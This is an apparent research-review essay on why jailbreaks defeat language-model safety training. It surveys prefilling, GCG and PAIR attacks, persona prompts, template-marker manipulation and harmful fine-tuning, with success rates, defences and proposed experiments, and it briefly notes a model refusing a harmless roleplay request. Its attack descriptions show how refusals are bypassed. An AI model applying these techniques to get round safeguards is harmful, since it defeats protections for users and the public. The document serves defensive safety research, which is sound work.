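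Competing objectives could make a model comply even with a plainly worded request of a kind it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to each request without changing its wording. GPT-4 complied with seven of the 32 requests when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, compared with two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It complied with eight when given rules that excluded the usual ways of refusing, compared with none when the rules were inverted. With so few requests, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be.

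However, the inverted rules encouraged the model to apologise, so they weren't a neutral comparison. A list of irrelevant rules would have been better. If that list had worked as well as the original rules, it would probably have been because safety training hadn't covered prompts with long lists of rules, which is another example of mismatched generalisation.

The same attack can fit either explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both class harmful requests presented as educational under competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. But in Chua and colleagues' tests on Llama, PAIR's education-style rewrites didn't register as harmful, so there was little conflict between safety training and the training to be helpful. Competing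 objectives better explain persona prompts, which did register as harmful.

Combined attacks are also ambiguous evidence. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* uses them to test mismatched generalisation, on the theory that a model can resist several techniques separately but not together. Wei and colleagues' strongest combination worked on 94% of the requests tested on GPT-4, but it used techniques based on both explanations.

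Chowdhury and colleagues divided the text around each request in a roleplay prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, then tested all eight combinations while keeping the request the same. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when other parts were present. Unfamiliar wording in the request can't explain this, although the whole prompt might still have been unlike anything in the safety training.

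*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of competition, from inside the model. It studied an attack that takes a phrase inviting the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's turn to just after it. The researchers switched off individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. They then amplified the output of either three safety heads or three continuation heads, without changing the prompts. On one set of requests, the attack's success rate was 16.0% originally, 4.4% with stronger safety heads and 64.2% with stronger continuation heads.

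This shows that some parts of the model push towards refusing and others towards continuing, and that changing the balance between them changes whether the model refuses. It doesn't show that the conflict comes from the training objectives. Deng and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on this attack and cut the answers off at 32 tokens, so the figures provide little evidence about other attacks or about how useful a full answer would have been.

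More varied safety training should help with mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues think competing objectives are harder to fix, because safety training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. But one of their results suggests that more training examples can help with both. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful roleplay, and the model resisted every roleplay attack Wei and colleagues tried, though it also refused a harmless request framed the same way. At least one other attack still worked on each of the 32 harmful requests.

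### Does safety training change only the start of an answer?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. They call this shallow alignment. To measure it, they compared chat models with the base models they were made from, using

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \big\|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

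Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of a harmful answer before its $k$-th token, and each $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence on 330 harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

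Suppose safety training reduces a model's chance of beginning a harmful answer to 0.1%, but leaves it with a 95% chance of finishing one it has begun. In normal use, the model gives a harmful answer to about one request in a thousand. If an attacker can write the opening of the answer, the model finishes it 95% of the time.

Prefilling attacks supply the opening of the model's answer. Llama 2's chat model gave no harmful answers to the requests alone. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, 57.0%. The requests were the same, so gaps in the wordings covered by training can't explain the difference. Supplying a refusal had the opposite effect. Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues began its answers with a short apology and refusal.

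Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon stops beginning harmful ones, so training rarely penalises what would have come next. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, under its assumptions, two common training methods mainly change the early tokens and leave later ones close to the base model's.

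To address this, the researchers trained Llama 2 to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They took 256 harmful requests and, in half of the training examples, put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The success rate for prefilling five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate for GCG's suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. GCG searches for text that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing, so we would expect this training to weaken it. But the attack still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so shallow alignment probably isn't the only weakness it exploits.

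Shallow alignment isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that made unsafe tokens much less likely throughout the answer. Its effect between tokens 20 and 100 was 2.7 times that of standard training, and the models also resisted prefilling better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before deciding whether to answer. Safety training changed the whole assessment, not just the first few tokens, and had the largest effect near the decision.

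In this explanation, the fault lies at the beginning of the answer. That is compatible with input keying, since the request could determine whether the model starts to refuse, and the model might never switch afterward. The competing-objectives explanation also predicts that prefilling will work, because a model trained to predict text tends to continue what it has started.

### Safety trigger tokens

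If the opening of an answer matters so much, developers can use it for defence. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that refusals nearly always begin with the same token. In 72 refusals sampled from each of eight models, "I" came first at least 86% of the time, and every time for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They call this a safety trigger token, and they made each of four open models begin every answer with its usual trigger token.

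PAIR's success rate on Vicuna 7B fell from 88% to 6%. Beginning with the neutral word "Hi" reduced it only to 46%, so preventing the model's preferred opening explains only part of the effect. The disguised requests were the same in each test, so the model must have had enough information to refuse most of them, even though it had complied before. This is evidence against the idea that the new wording completely hid the harm.

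The defence worked less well on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it reduced PAIR's success rate from 78% to 34%. It also made Gemma 2 9B refuse more of the harmless XSTest prompts, 20.8% instead of 12.0%, and lowered Qwen's score on a programming test from 72% to 63%, even after the researchers removed the extra introductory text.

Gu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using suffixes meant to make the model continue agreeably after "I". None of the 20 requests succeeded on any of the four models, but the suffixes came from a search on Llama 2 alone, so this wasn't a strong test for the other three. In one example, Llama 2 began by saying it was happy to help and then refused, so safety training had evidently affected more than the opening, at least in that answer.

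### Does the model decide at the chat markers?

Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse less often without the marker tokens between the request and the answer. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) later called these markers the template region and argued that models rely on them too heavily when deciding whether a request is safe.

Researchers tested six open models. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of the information its attention heads read from the markers with information recorded during a harmless request. Changing only a few heads made the model much more inclined to comply. Making the same replacement at the request's own tokens had much less effect. When they kept the replacement in place throughout the answer, it got past refusals about as often as ordinary jailbreaks, or more often. Successful jailbreaks also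 lowered the harm reading at every marker.

These results show that information at the markers affects the decision, but not that relying on it is a bad shortcut. The markers come after the request, so attention may already have gathered a summary of the request there. If so, replacing that summary should affect the decision more than replacing the words it came from. This explanation is therefore best understood as a version of input keying that also specifies where in the prompt the model makes the decision.

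Leong and colleagues then moved the check into the answer, using a harm probe built at the markers to monitor the answer's tokens. When the probe detected harm, they strengthened the harm signal to trigger a refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 11.9% for PAIR and from 89.3% to zero for a persona attack. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 56.6% to 16.2%. This supports the hypothesis's prediction that an answer can reveal harm that the prompt-side check missed, although these attacks weren't designed to fool the probe.

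*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) connects this explanation with shallow alignment. It reports that when the markers were inserted again partway through a harmful answer, the model's hidden representations at the markers showed the harm much more clearly than those at the answer's own tokens. The signal became clearer as the answer got longer. So a model that continues a harmful answer can still have information about the harm, but may not use it unless something prompts it to decide again whether to continue.

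### Are all neural networks vulnerable to optimised inputs?

Researchers knew long before chatbots that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier give almost any label. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to safety training. It argues that for any trained network and almost any behaviour, some input will usually produce that behaviour.

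In early text experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the better of two search programs made GPT-2, which had no safety training, write a chosen toxic phrase 84% of the time, but it succeeded only 8% of the time on Vicuna. The low rate didn't show that Vicuna was secure, because the researchers then found that such programs could fail even when a working input was known to exist. Pictures, like soft prompts, can be changed by small amounts, and altered pictures readily made models that accept images produce harmful text. The researchers expected better text searches to succeed too, and one called GCG soon did.

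This explanation predicts that optimised inputs will defeat a safety measure wherever it acts. Circuit breakers and Safe Latent Diffusion do not depend on a particular wording, yet stronger searches defeated circuit breakers, and an adaptive form of embedding inversion defeated Safe Latent Diffusion. If adversarial prompts worked only because safety measures were keyed to the input, both should have resisted these attacks better.

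Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of language-model defences with the history of image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of altered pictures gave little protection against new attacks. Searching for new attacks throughout training did help, but mainly against the kinds of attack included in the search. AdvUnlearn fits this pattern, since it resisted one method of searching for adversarial prompts much better than a newer one.

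General vulnerability can't explain everything, because some prompts work without being optimised, such as asking about the past instead of the present, or asking an image generator for a red bird after its developer erased "a bird". Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often make sense to a human reader and work on many requests, unlike most of the inputs that fool classifiers. Some also work on several models. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites research by Angell and colleagues linking this to similarities in how the models represent text. That suggests such attacks exploit something the models have in common, rather than accidental flaws in one network.

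The explanation also leaves open how hard it is to find a working input. Two models may both have such inputs, but one may take far longer to break.

### Does the ability remain in the model?

A simpler explanation is that safety measures fail because they leave the forbidden ability in the weights. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that existing defences haven't fully deleted harmful knowledge, which allows jailbreaks to bring it out. It proposes finding and unlearning that knowledge while protecting the rest. This explanation is the hypothesis's second claim, but it doesn't require the measure to be keyed to the input. Circuit breakers, for example, train on harmful answers and still leave the ability in place.

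Retraining provides strong evidence that refusal training leaves in the model the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers to other requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. That is too little training to teach a model much about so many subjects. Even retraining on ordinary conversation summaries raised the share to 23.4%.

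If alignment is shallow, refusal should also be easy to undo in this way. When Qi and colleagues limited how much the first five tokens of an answer could change during retraining, the rate of harmful answers was only 4.6% after retraining on the harmful examples and 3.2% after retraining on the summaries. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) develops a similar defence around the tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base model. Protecting the opening of an answer can therefore preserve refusal without removing any of the model's knowledge.

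Many jailbreaks work only if the model can still produce the harmful output, but that doesn't explain which prompts succeed. AdvUnlearn, for example, blocked most attempts by one method of searching for adversarial prompts, while leaving the image-generating network unchanged. Removing the ability also isn't realistic for every kind of harm. A model that had never learned about a dangerous virus could still be useful, but one that couldn't write a threatening letter would probably be bad at writing letters in general.

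### Telling the explanations apart

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks act at several stages instead of exploiting a single weakness. The table shows which results each explanation predicts. "Yes" means the explanation predicts the result, "no" means the result would be surprising if the fault it describes were the only one, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction. If a column has two "yes" entries, the result can't distinguish between those two explanations.

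| Explanation | Plain rewording works | Prefilling works | Optimised inputs defeat output-keyed measures | Brief retraining undoes the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in coverage (input keying, mismatched generalisation) | Yes | No | No | – |
| Reliance on chat markers | Yes | – | No | – |
| Competing objectives | No | Yes | – | – |
| Shallow alignment | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| General vulnerability | No | No | Yes | – |
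| Ability left in the weights | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Existing studies usually change one thing at a time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added past-tense requests to the training data, while Qi and colleagues added refusals that begin partway through an answer. A better experiment would combine the two, as Chowdhury and colleagues combined the parts of a roleplay prompt. Researchers could train four copies of one model on the same harmful subjects and the same number of examples, with one copy for each combination of request wording (plain or varied) and refusal position (at the start of the answer or at different points within it).

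They would then test all four copies on new kinds of rewording. If gaps in coverage are the main problem, training on varied requests should help whether the refusals come early or late in the response. If shallow alignment is the main problem, training on later refusals should help even when every training request was plainly worded, because the model could stop after starting a harmful answer. Measuring the harm signal at the request and at the markers would show where any remaining attacks succeed.

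Researchers could test for competing objectives by taking plainly worded requests and adding either instructions that discourage refusal or equally long instructions about something irrelevant. If both kinds of instructions work equally well, the prompts probably succeed because they are unfamiliar. If only the first kind works, competing objectives are a better explanation.

A fifth model, trained without the harmful material, would help distinguish general vulnerability from an ability left in the weights, as in the controls for unlearning. If the same adaptive search made all five models begin their answers by agreeing to help, that would be consistent with general vulnerability. If only the other four then answered new questions correctly, safety training must have left the knowledge in their weights.
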